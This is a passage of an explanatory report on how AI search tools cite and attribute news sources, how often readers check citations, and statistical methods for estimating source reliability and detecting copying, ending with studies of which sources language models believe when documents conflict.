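When Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines in early 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences in their answers, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are now outdated, but later tests have also found problems.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test in which the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results, but the tools still answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrongly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error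 pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. The tools were bad at identifying the source of a text they were given, but the test didn't measure how often a linked page supports a claim.

In early 2026, at the request of *The New York Times*, an AI startup called Oumi put questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions compiled by OpenAI, to Google and compared the AI Overviews with the passages they linked to. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the 1,609 overviews had the right answer. In 630 of them, the answer was right and the linked passages supported every claim. Another 842, or 57 per cent of the correct overviews, had the right answer but contained at least one claim that the linked passages did not support.

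The *Times* reported that 56 per cent of correct answers lacked full support, up from 37 per cent a few months earlier, when Google was using an older model. Webb gives the same two percentages, but as shares of all the answers to a smaller set of 158 questions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 60 and 42 per cent. The rise is about as large either way, but an assistant that repeated the *Times*'s sentence and linked to the article would be slightly wrong even though it would pass every citation test.

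An "unsupported" overview can still be correct. A single unsupported detail puts an overview in that group, and Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google had highlighted, so support may have existed elsewhere on the page. Another AI model did the judging, and people checked only a small sample of its work. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". False claims that a source does support matter more for inherited errors. In the overviews that got the answer wrong, the linked passages supported about half of the claims, but Webb's figures do not show how many of those supported claims were the wrong answers themselves.

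Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories in six languages. The best four got more than 90 per cent right. When the researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, they found that in 33 per cent the chatbot had answered faithfully from a different source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot used the figure of 10 to 12 per cent from English-language reports.

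The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the BBC's, even though the BBC's figure was not necessarily the better one, so not all of these are inherited errors. They do show how naming a source can help when sources differ. "Indians make up 10 to 12 per cent of merchant sailors" doesn't reveal that sources disagree, while "English-language shipping reports put the share at 10 to 12 per cent" at least shows a Hindi reader where the number came from.

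### When the answer names the wrong source

An attribution can be accurate and still name an outlet that did not do the reporting. Many outlets publish stories from agencies such as AFP with few changes. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, its answer used the phrase "According to RTBF". The RTBF articles it cited came almost entirely from agencies and carried joint bylines such as "RTBF with AFP". RTBF's evaluator said that assistants often presented agency material as RTBF's own reporting.

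Readers judge a claim by whether its source could have known it. "According to RTBF" suggests that RTBF's journalists obtained the death toll themselves. If a second answer credits the same AFP figure to a French newspaper, a reader will think that two newsrooms have confirmed it, when only AFP has. The Tow Center found the same problem with reprints. Perplexity Pro cited copies of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites in three out of ten queries, although its maker had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages.

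The *Miami Herald*'s website, for example, carries the *Times* article on AI Overviews, with the sentence crediting the *Times* at the foot of the page. A system that works from short passages could easily miss that sentence and write "according to the *Miami Herald*", although the *Herald* did none of the reporting. Even "according to *The New York Times*" would leave out Oumi, which did the counting. The most informative wording would name Oumi first and then the newspaper that commissioned the work.

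Assistants also credit news outlets with the views of people those outlets interview. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the online news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, but the finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. This mistake made the claim look weaker than it was, since a climate researcher is better placed than a newsroom to make it. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini used phrases such as "according to CBC News" but linked to no CBC page, and CBC's evaluators could not find the statements in their own coverage outside interviews with experts.

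### What readers do with a citation

Very few readers open the links in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked on a link inside the AI summary in 1 per cent of visits to search pages that had one. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be a little higher. Many of the searches were also too trivial for their answers to be worth checking.

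People don't check sources much more when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students checked most with ChatGPT, where the click rate was still only about 12 per cent, yet they were satisfied with most answers. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits what Pew found on a much larger scale.

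Citations affect readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, some one and some five. The software added the citations after the chatbot had written its answer, so they did not affect its content. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links that the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

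In one experiment, participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more than random ones. Five links raised trust no more than one. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10 per cent. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts. The links were small numerals, so the experiment didn't test how readers respond to "according to" in the sentence itself.

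*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports better results for a different kind of citation, in a chatbot that analyses data and lets users hover over a claim to see the calculation behind it. In two online experiments, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without an explanation. When the display also highlighted inconsistencies between a claim and its evidence, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate. But an error copied from a source matches that source, so there is no such inconsistency to highlight. A display for web answers would have to show disagreement between sources, such as Wikipedia's two dates for the museum.

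Readers also blame the outlets that an answer names. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 British adults and workshops with 36 more. Of the survey respondents, 35 per cent instinctively agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When respondents assigned blame for an error, 20 per cent put a high share on the technology, 18 per cent on the companies that provide it and 13 per cent on news providers. Workshop participants tended to blame the AI tool for a wrong date, but to shift blame towards the named outlet when a mistake changed the meaning of a story.

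The BBC has a stake in this subject, and the assistants made the errors in the workshops, so the outlets had done nothing wrong. When an error does come from the source material, blaming the source is sometimes fair. *Cureus*, for example, published a paper that treated bixonimania as a real condition. But CBC's NATO story was correct when it came out in 2023, so CBC deserves no blame for Copilot's use of it two years later. An answer that gave the story's date would let readers tell these cases apart.

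### Informing readers or leaving the work to them

There is a strong case for naming the source in the sentence itself, because this informs readers who will never click a link. A reader who sees that a claim comes from the Kremlin, or from a man's own blog, can discount it at once. Some readers also know more about a source than the assistant does. A doctor may recognise the name of a journal with lax standards, and a resident of Kingston may remember when a local museum opened.

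Links are useful even if hardly anyone opens them, because one careful reader can find a mistake for everyone else, as CBC's evaluators did with Copilot's NATO answer. Publishers and researchers need links for the same reason. Removing them would make inherited errors harder to find but no less common.

A link is a weak safeguard for the individual reader, though, especially against inherited errors. Suppose 100,000 people see an answer that dates the Marley museum to 1987 and links to a blog with that year. At the rate Pew found, about 1,000 of them will open the link. They will find the same wrong date and probably leave more confident in it. To discover the mistake, they would need a second, independent page. Pratik Verma, head of the AI company Okahu, rightly advised *Times* readers to compare each source with another.

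Relying on readers to follow that advice is unreasonable. If each of the 100,000 spent two minutes looking for a second source, together they would spend more than 3,300 hours checking one date. The assistant could run the same search in seconds, before anyone saw the answer. Google tells people, in a line under its overviews, to double-check them, but companies have good evidence that most people won't. (The later section on the law covers a Munich court's view of readers who do not check links.) A company that adds links but does no checking gains its readers' trust without doing the work that would justify it.

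Attribution is most useful when the assistant uses it to report the result of a check. An assistant that has found the *Gleaner*'s article can state 1986 as fact and link to the evidence. One that has found only Wikipedia's two dates should give both and name the page. But an assistant can't search for a second source for every sentence, or mark every line "could not confirm". To decide which claims need the warning, it has to estimate how often a given source is right about that kind of fact.

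## How can a system work out how far to trust a source?

The pages an assistant retrieves often contradict one another. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of unambiguous questions. An assistant that states one version as fact has chosen between the sources. To choose sensibly, it needs an estimate of each source's reliability, meaning the probability that the source is right on that kind of question, and a way to combine the estimates.

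### One newspaper against several blogs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can combine reports from sources of different reliability. Suppose a newspaper reports that a museum has closed for good, while some blogs report that it is still open. Nothing else favours either claim, so the odds start even. On questions like this, the newspaper is right 90 per cent of the time and each blog 60 per cent.

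If the museum has closed, the chance that the newspaper reports a closure is 0.9. If it is open, the chance is 0.1. The report is therefore nine times as likely if the museum has closed, and it moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. Each blog pushes the other way by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. As long as the sources are independent, the factors multiply, so against *k* blogs:

odds that the newspaper is right = 9 ÷ 1.5ᵏ

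Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives a probability.

| Sources against the newspaper | Odds | Probability that the newspaper is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.90 |
| Three independent blogs | 9 ÷ 3.38 = 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Six independent blogs | 9 ÷ 11.39 = 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Six blogs that copied one another | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 | 0.86 |

If the blogs copied one another, only one of the six counts as evidence. The last two rows describe the same seven pages with the same wording, but the museum has probably closed in one case and is probably open in the other. The newspaper would have to be right 98.6 per cent of the time to reach 0.86 against six independent blogs. Knowing whether sources are independent is therefore as useful as knowing how reliable they are.

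For questions with many possible answers, such as the year a museum opened, *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives each source a factor of *nA* ÷ (1 − *A*), where *A* is the source's reliability and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. With ten possible wrong years, the newspaper's factor is 90 and each blog's is 15. Two independent blogs that agree on a year then outweigh the newspaper, by 15 × 15 = 225 to 90, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake when ten are possible.

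This assumes that all ten mistakes are equally common, which is rarely true. Someone who gets the Marley museum's opening year wrong is much more likely to write 1987 than 1962. Dong and colleagues note that outdated values and near misses are more common than other errors, and they offer a version of their method that accounts for this.

### Scoring sources when nobody knows the answers

A developer could estimate the figures of 90 and 60 per cent by checking a few hundred claims from each source by hand, but this is slow and the web has millions of sources. Truth discovery avoids most of this checking. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses the term for methods that resolve conflicts between sources by estimating how reliable each source is.

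The idea is older than the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual clinicians made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entries. Their data came from anaesthetists who had read the same forms on 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. The method goes back and forth between the patients and the anaesthetists:

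1. Guess each patient's true category, for example by taking the most common rating.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each anaesthetist gave each rating to patients in each category. This gives every anaesthetist a table of error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out new probabilities for each patient, so that careful anaesthetists count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

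In step 3, the probability that a patient belongs to category *k* is proportional to π(*k*) × θ₁ × θ₂ × …, where π(*k*) is the share of all patients in that category and each θ is the probability that one anaesthetist would give a patient of category *k* the rating he or she gave this patient. This is Bayes' rule again, with estimated reliabilities in place of known ones. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted a modern version to the same data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, and it left almost no doubt about the categories of 40 of the 45 patients.

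Dawid and Skene gave each person a table of error rates because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistake a person tends to make. Pullin and colleagues also analysed the work of five dentists who looked for cavities on X-rays. By the model's estimates, four of them recognised a healthy tooth at least 90 per cent of the time but spotted only 41 to 71 per cent of cavities. The fifth spotted 91 per cent of cavities but recognised only 69 per cent of healthy teeth. For the same tooth, a finding of no cavity would therefore be more reliable from the fifth dentist than from any of the others.

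TruthFinder, a 2007 algorithm by Yin, Han and Yu, applied the same back-and-forth to websites. It scores a claim by the probability that at least one of the sites making it is right, then scores each site by the scores of its claims. A claim shared by three blogs, each with a reliability of 0.6, would score 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94, which is higher than the newspaper's 0.90. Under Bayes' rule, the same claim has a probability of only 0.27. The results differ because TruthFinder's formula ignores the sites that disagree. Yin and his co-authors noticed that the scores were too high and added a factor to damp them.

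Going back and forth can also make a wrong majority look better and better. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
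| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source A has every employer right. D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake about Stonebraker. A majority vote gets the employers of DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. If the system then scores the sources against the result of that vote, C and D get 100 per cent, E gets 80, A gets 40 and B gets 20. In the next round, C, D and E carry more weight, and the three wrong answers win by a wider margin.

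### Finding the copies

False stories spread from site to site in this way. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

A system can often detect copying from shared mistakes. Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France may never have met, but if both write that it is Grenoble, a teacher will look at where they sat. Dong and colleagues turn this into a formula. For two sources that agree on *a* true claims, agree on *b* false ones and disagree on *d*:

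odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × [(1 − ε + *c*ε)/(1 − ε)]ᵃ × [(*cn* + ε − *c*ε)/ε]ᵇ × (1 − *c*)ᵈ

Here α is the probability of copying before any comparison, ε is the share of independently made claims that are false, *c* is the share of a copier's claims that it copies, and *n* is again the number of possible wrong answers. A test on bookstores used 0.2 for α and ε, 0.8 for *c* and 100 for *n*. With those values, each shared true claim multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. Each shared false claim multiplies them by about 400, because two independent sources would give the same wrong answer 4 times in 10,000, while a copier and its source would do so about 1,600 times in 10,000.

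Suppose two sources agree on three claims and never disagree. The probability that one copied from the other rises from 20 to only 30 per cent if all three claims are true, but to over 99 per cent if one of them is false.

Finding the copiers and identifying the false claims depend on each other, so the system again alternates between the two. In the example of the computer scientists, the method at first puts the probability of copying between A and B at 87 per cent as well, because they agree on three employers. Once it has discounted the votes of C, D and E, the claims that A and B share start to look true, and the probability falls to 18 per cent. When source accuracy is included too, the method gets all five employers right and rates A at 97 per cent and C at 40.

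Copiers keep part of their vote, since they may have checked some claims themselves. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40 per cent chance of being linked by copying, the first counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. Together they count as 2.14 votes instead of three.

Dong and colleagues tested these ideas on 877 online bookstores that listed who wrote 1,263 computer science books. The stores disagreed, with an average of four different author lists per book. The researchers had the names from the covers of 100 of the books.

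| Method | Books with the right authors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79 |
| Discounting copies | 83 |
| Doing both | 87 |
| Doing both, and treating similar lists as partial agreement | 89 |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a simple majority vote. The bookstores that others copied most were not especially accurate. A vote among only the ten most copied stores got 58 books right.

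Detection works by comparing many claims, so it is weak against liars who have a good record and copy only in part. In another simulation, 1,000 dishonest sources that all took every claim from one of their number could not overturn a single true answer against 25 ordinary sources. But four were enough when the one they copied was right about everything else and the others took only about 80 per cent of their claims from it. (A later section covers pages that someone has planted to deceive a search agent.)

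It also helps little with breaking news. On the night of the Sago mine disaster, a system that compared news outlets' past stories would have found mostly accurate, independent newsrooms, and missed that all of them were relying on the same garbled message. A shared mistake also isn't always a sign of copying. Two people who separately looked up NATO's membership in 2022 would both have written 30, and both pages would be wrong today. In cases like these, a system does better to check what each page names as its source, such as the hoax preprint in the *Cureus* article's references.

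### Separating the source's errors from the reader's

A system can also trust a source too little because of errors the source didn't make. Software that collects facts from web pages sometimes misreads them, and in the resulting database a misreading looks just like a false claim by the source. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a method developed at Google to tell the two apart.

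One example uses five programs to extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight web pages. Four of the pages give the United States, two falsely give Kenya, and two don't mention his nationality. Because the programs make mistakes, they produce twelve readings of "USA" and twelve of "Kenya", so counting the readings gives a tie. But three of the programs are good and usually agree, while most of the mistaken "Kenya" readings come from the other two. The method first estimates what each page contains, and finds that four pages probably give the United States and two Kenya. It then estimates which answer is right. If each page is right 60 per cent of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that Obama is American is 0.995.

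The full procedure alternates between four estimates:

1. the probability *C* that a page really contains a given claim, based on the programs that found it there and those that did not
2. the probability *T* that the claim is true, based on all the pages that contain it
3. the accuracy of each page, which is the sum of *C* × *T* over its claims, divided by the sum of *C*
4. the error rates of each program

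A claim that the page probably doesn't contain has a low *C*, so it hardly affects the page's estimated accuracy. The same method matters for AI answers because it separates errors the assistant invented from errors it took from a source. If a developer scored sources by checking an assistant's past answers without this step, Gemini's invented tariffs on fentanyl goods would count against the White House page. According to Dong and colleagues, misreadings were far more common in Google's data than errors on the pages.

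Google ran the method on 2.8 billion extracted facts and produced scores for 119 million pages. By default, every source started with an accuracy of 0.8. In another version, the researchers set the starting values by comparing each source with Freebase, a database of known facts, which cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers in the test, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. Still, it makes sense that some known answers would help, because they let the method start from something other than the majority view.

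The accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other sites link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. An assistant that relies on a search engine's popularity ranking could therefore miss many accurate sources. The Google team did not solve the problem of sites copying from one another, because in 2015 nobody could run the methods for detecting it on billions of pages.

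### Putting the scores to work in RAG

A standard RAG system ranks documents only by how closely they match the question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, add a score for each source, which the system estimates before it goes into use:

1. It puts a set of factual questions to each source separately. A language model answers using only that source's documents, or replies that it doesn't know.
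2. For each question, the sources vote on the answer. At first all votes count equally.
3. A source's reliability, *w*, is the number of its answers that match the winning answers, divided by the number of questions it answered.
4. The system converts *w* into a voting weight, *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. It then repeats the vote until the weights settle.

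A filter throws out answers that the source's documents do not support, which keeps the model's own inventions from counting against the source. When a user asks a question, the system goes down its list of sources from the most reliable, stops once it has found four with something relevant, and takes a weighted vote:

chosen answer = the answer with the largest total *v* among the sources that gave it

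For a yes-or-no question, *N* would be 2, so the newspaper from the earlier example would have 0.8 votes and each blog 0.2. If every source voted, the newspaper would beat three blogs and lose to six, as it does under Bayes' rule. With the limit of four sources, only three of the six blogs would vote, and the newspaper would win by 0.8 to 0.6. The formula has no term for copying, so blogs that had copied one another would count as much as independent ones.

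Hwang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions with artificial sources, whose average reliability was 0.6. It consistently beat standard RAG and unweighted voting, and did nearly as well as a version that was given the true reliabilities. One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which was correct. The system had estimated the reliability of the first two at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so it chose the third source's answer.

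Consulting only a few good sources also saves a lot of computing. With 1,000 sources, a vote of all of them was right 78.0 per cent of the time. A vote of the four most reliable sources that had relevant documents was right 76.8 per cent of the time and required processing 99 per cent less text. When the researchers chose the four most reliable sources without checking relevance, accuracy fell to 68.9 per cent, because a reliable source doesn't help with a question it doesn't cover.

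They also tried the scoring step on three real sources: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The system turned each of their claims into a yes-or-no question and checked it against 20 Google News results.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
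| Account on X | 244 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The estimates are close and rank the three sources correctly. Prominent politicians are an easy case, though, because many people write about their claims. The system judged about 95 per cent of Politician A's claims correctly but only 80 per cent of the account's claims, which were newer and had less coverage.

A simpler approach is to score types of source instead of individual ones. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type:

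score = similarity × λ(source type)

They chose the values of λ themselves, for health questions:

| Source type | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57 and ranks above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27. In a test with 120 documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

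That gain is less impressive than it looks, because "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic. A better measure for inherited errors is the share of top-five places taken by ten misleading documents that the researchers had added. That share fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across ten questions, and it rose on two of the questions. The researchers had also labelled all ten documents as user-generated or AI-generated, so the system could mark them down by type. When misleading documents were given a more respectable label, the method was worse at keeping them out.

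Models may also learn which sources to trust without anyone giving them a score. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, suggest that this can happen as a by-product of training. The idea behind implicit meta-learning is that a model picks up facts from its training text and, at the same time, picks up which kinds of text are worth learning from. This would help with answers that cite nothing, where there are no retrieved pages to rerank. But a developer can read and correct a table of scores, while trust that a model has learned is spread through its internal numbers. It might also depend on superficial signs, such as an abstract and a reference list, which the bixonimania preprints could supply as easily as a real paper. (The next section looks at which sources models favour when nobody has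 trained them to weigh reliability.)

### What a score can hide

A reliability score is an average over many claims, and a user asks about only one. *The New York Times* would have kept an excellent score despite its wrong front page on the Sago disaster, because one error barely affects an average over thousands of stories. A high score also makes the rare mistake harder to correct. If a newspaper is right 99 per cent of the time, it takes twelve independent blogs to outweigh it on a yes-or-no question. If its score is 100 per cent, no amount of contrary evidence can outweigh it, and Dong and colleagues warn against scores that extreme. A score can also be out of date. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a reliable account that hackers take over and use to spread falsehoods before anyone has revised its score.

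Reliability also varies by subject, but most sources provide too little evidence for a separate score on each one. In Google's data, 74 per cent of pages yielded fewer than five facts. Dong and colleagues therefore scored a page on one kind of fact where they had enough data and otherwise pooled it with the rest of its website. A pooled score can still mislead, because a site can earn it on easy or irrelevant facts. A site about Hindi films could score very well if most of the facts collected from it were that the films are in Hindi.

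On specialised subjects there may be hardly any sources to compare. Bixonimania is the extreme case. Before the hoax became known, the pages that mentioned the disease all treated it as real, and medical textbooks had no entry for it. The voting system described by Hwang and colleagues does not count sources with nothing relevant, so every vote would have supported the disease's existence. These methods settle disagreements between sources, but there may be no source that contradicts a well-made hoax. A system would need another rule for such cases, for example one that requires much stronger evidence for a disease missing from every standard reference work.

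Scoring sources by type would have made matters worse once *Cureus* published its article, since a peer-reviewed paper gets the highest score in the table. Government pages get 0.90, and that would include the Kremlin's pages about Vladimir Putin. The scores were meant for health questions, where a government agency may deserve 0.90, but a developer who used them for political questions would favour whichever side in a dispute was in office.

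Scores from human raters have their own biases. Hwang and colleagues object to using reputation because it doesn't necessarily reflect how often a source is right, but it is difficult to find a better measure. For the two politicians, they used verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, which had judged 64 of Politician A's 388 claims true. But fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful, so this doesn't mean that five-sixths of everything the politician says is false. If checkers picked one politician's wildest remarks and another's routine ones, two equally honest people would get very different scores. A newspaper reader can ignore a rating that seems unfair, but a rating built into an assistant would affect every answer that draws on the source. Developers should at least publish the scores they use, so that outlets can challenge them.

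A system can easily treat new and small sources unfairly. In the table of source types, an unknown source gets 0.35, less than a blog, although the system knows only that it has no label. It would be fairer to start a new source near the average and adjust its score as its record grows. Pullin and colleagues do something like this for new raters, whom they treat as having already made eight judgements and got 60 per cent of them right. Under the same rule, a new local newspaper that got its first three stories right would score (4.8 + 3) ÷ (8 + 3), or 0.71, and one that got its first ten right would score 0.82. An established paper with 270 correct stories out of 300 would score 0.89, so the new paper would rank below it but well above a source with a poor record.

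A system can learn from experience how far to trust a source only if it keeps looking at sources with low trust scores. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their system adjust its trust scores after each question, according to how useful the top five documents had been. The scores for peer-reviewed papers, government pages, news and organisation reports all went up. Those for blogs and unknown sources stayed the same because none of their documents reached the top five. A developer could avoid this by regularly checking a random sample of low-ranked pages against known answers.

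## Which source do models believe when documents disagree?

If a developer gives a model no reliability scores, the model must still handle pages that contradict each other. Researchers test how it does this by putting conflicting documents directly into the prompt and changing one thing at a time, such as the name of a source or the number of times a claim appears. These tests leave out the search that normally comes first, which the next section covers.

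For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, an early test of this kind, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on both sides of contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side and asked for a yes or no answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

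The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what raised the win rate. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had little effect or lowered it. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the user's question raised it substantially, although the line contained no evidence. Wan and colleagues also asked the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, to rate how convincing a single paragraph was, but these ratings had little connection with the win rates.

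### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Wan and his co-authors left out web addresses and dates, so the models had only the text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, instead kept the content equally plausible and changed only the source.

The test has 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects do not exist, no model can have learned the right answer in training. The sources are fictional too: government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

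A model first sees the two tables without sources and chooses between answers A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to A, scaled so that A and B add up to 1. They then name a source for each table and measure again:

source preference = *P*(A, with sources named) − *P*(A, without sources)

For example, if the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.75, the preference is 20 percentage points in favour of A's source. Subtracting the first probability removes any leaning towards A that has nothing to do with the source. Models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so every pair appears in both orders. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

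Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both governments and newspapers over both private people and social media accounts. The combined ranking followed the same order, with governments ahead of newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

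The ranking shows which sources models tend to believe, but not whether they can tell which source is correct, since neither table was true. The test also can't show whether a model would rank sources differently depending on the subject.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models partly adapt their choice of source to the subject. They gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same content but different source labels, and asked which was better. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health papers but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. They adapted less with news outlets. The form of a source's name also mattered: GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name and 53 per cent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. An impostor with a convincing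 name might therefore do better than the real organisation under an unfamiliar one. However, the models were judging quality, and they might behave differently when choosing between conflicting claims.

An auditor who wants to know which outlets an assistant follows has to test its answers, because asking the model which sources it trusts is unreliable. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference went in the same direction as the choices but was stronger. In 38, the two went in opposite directions. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, favoured younger people when choosing between tables and older people when asked. Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches, and instructing models to disregard the source mostly failed in their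 tests.

Without named sources, nothing distinguished the two tables, so abstaining was the only justified response. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 per cent, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it a probability above 50 per cent. Naming the sources made little difference to most models.

### Repetition

A weak source could beat a government agency by appearing twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a social media claim that had extra support of three kinds:

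| Social media side | New evidence | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | A second witness | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | A second witness | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | None | 30.0 points |

All 13 models ended up favouring the social media claim in the first and third cases, but kept their preference for the government in the second.

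The models did almost the opposite of what Bayes' rule requires. They moved by 30 points when a source was simply repeated, but by only 6 when a second source supported it and the table was not shown twice, so they were responding mainly to the amount of text. This repetition bias is a serious weakness for RAG, because a search can easily return several reprints of one news agency story.

The researchers tried telling models to assess credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) worked better. They took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy of it to minimise

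0.2 × *D*(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model in ordinary cases. The second trains it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original would answer the same prompt without the repetition.

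When a government's claim conflicted with a claim that had no source, showing a table twice shifted the original model by 45.9 points. The fine-tuned model, given a prompt about credibility, shifted by 9.6 points, a 79.2 per cent reduction in the bias. The preference for governments also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about those sources.

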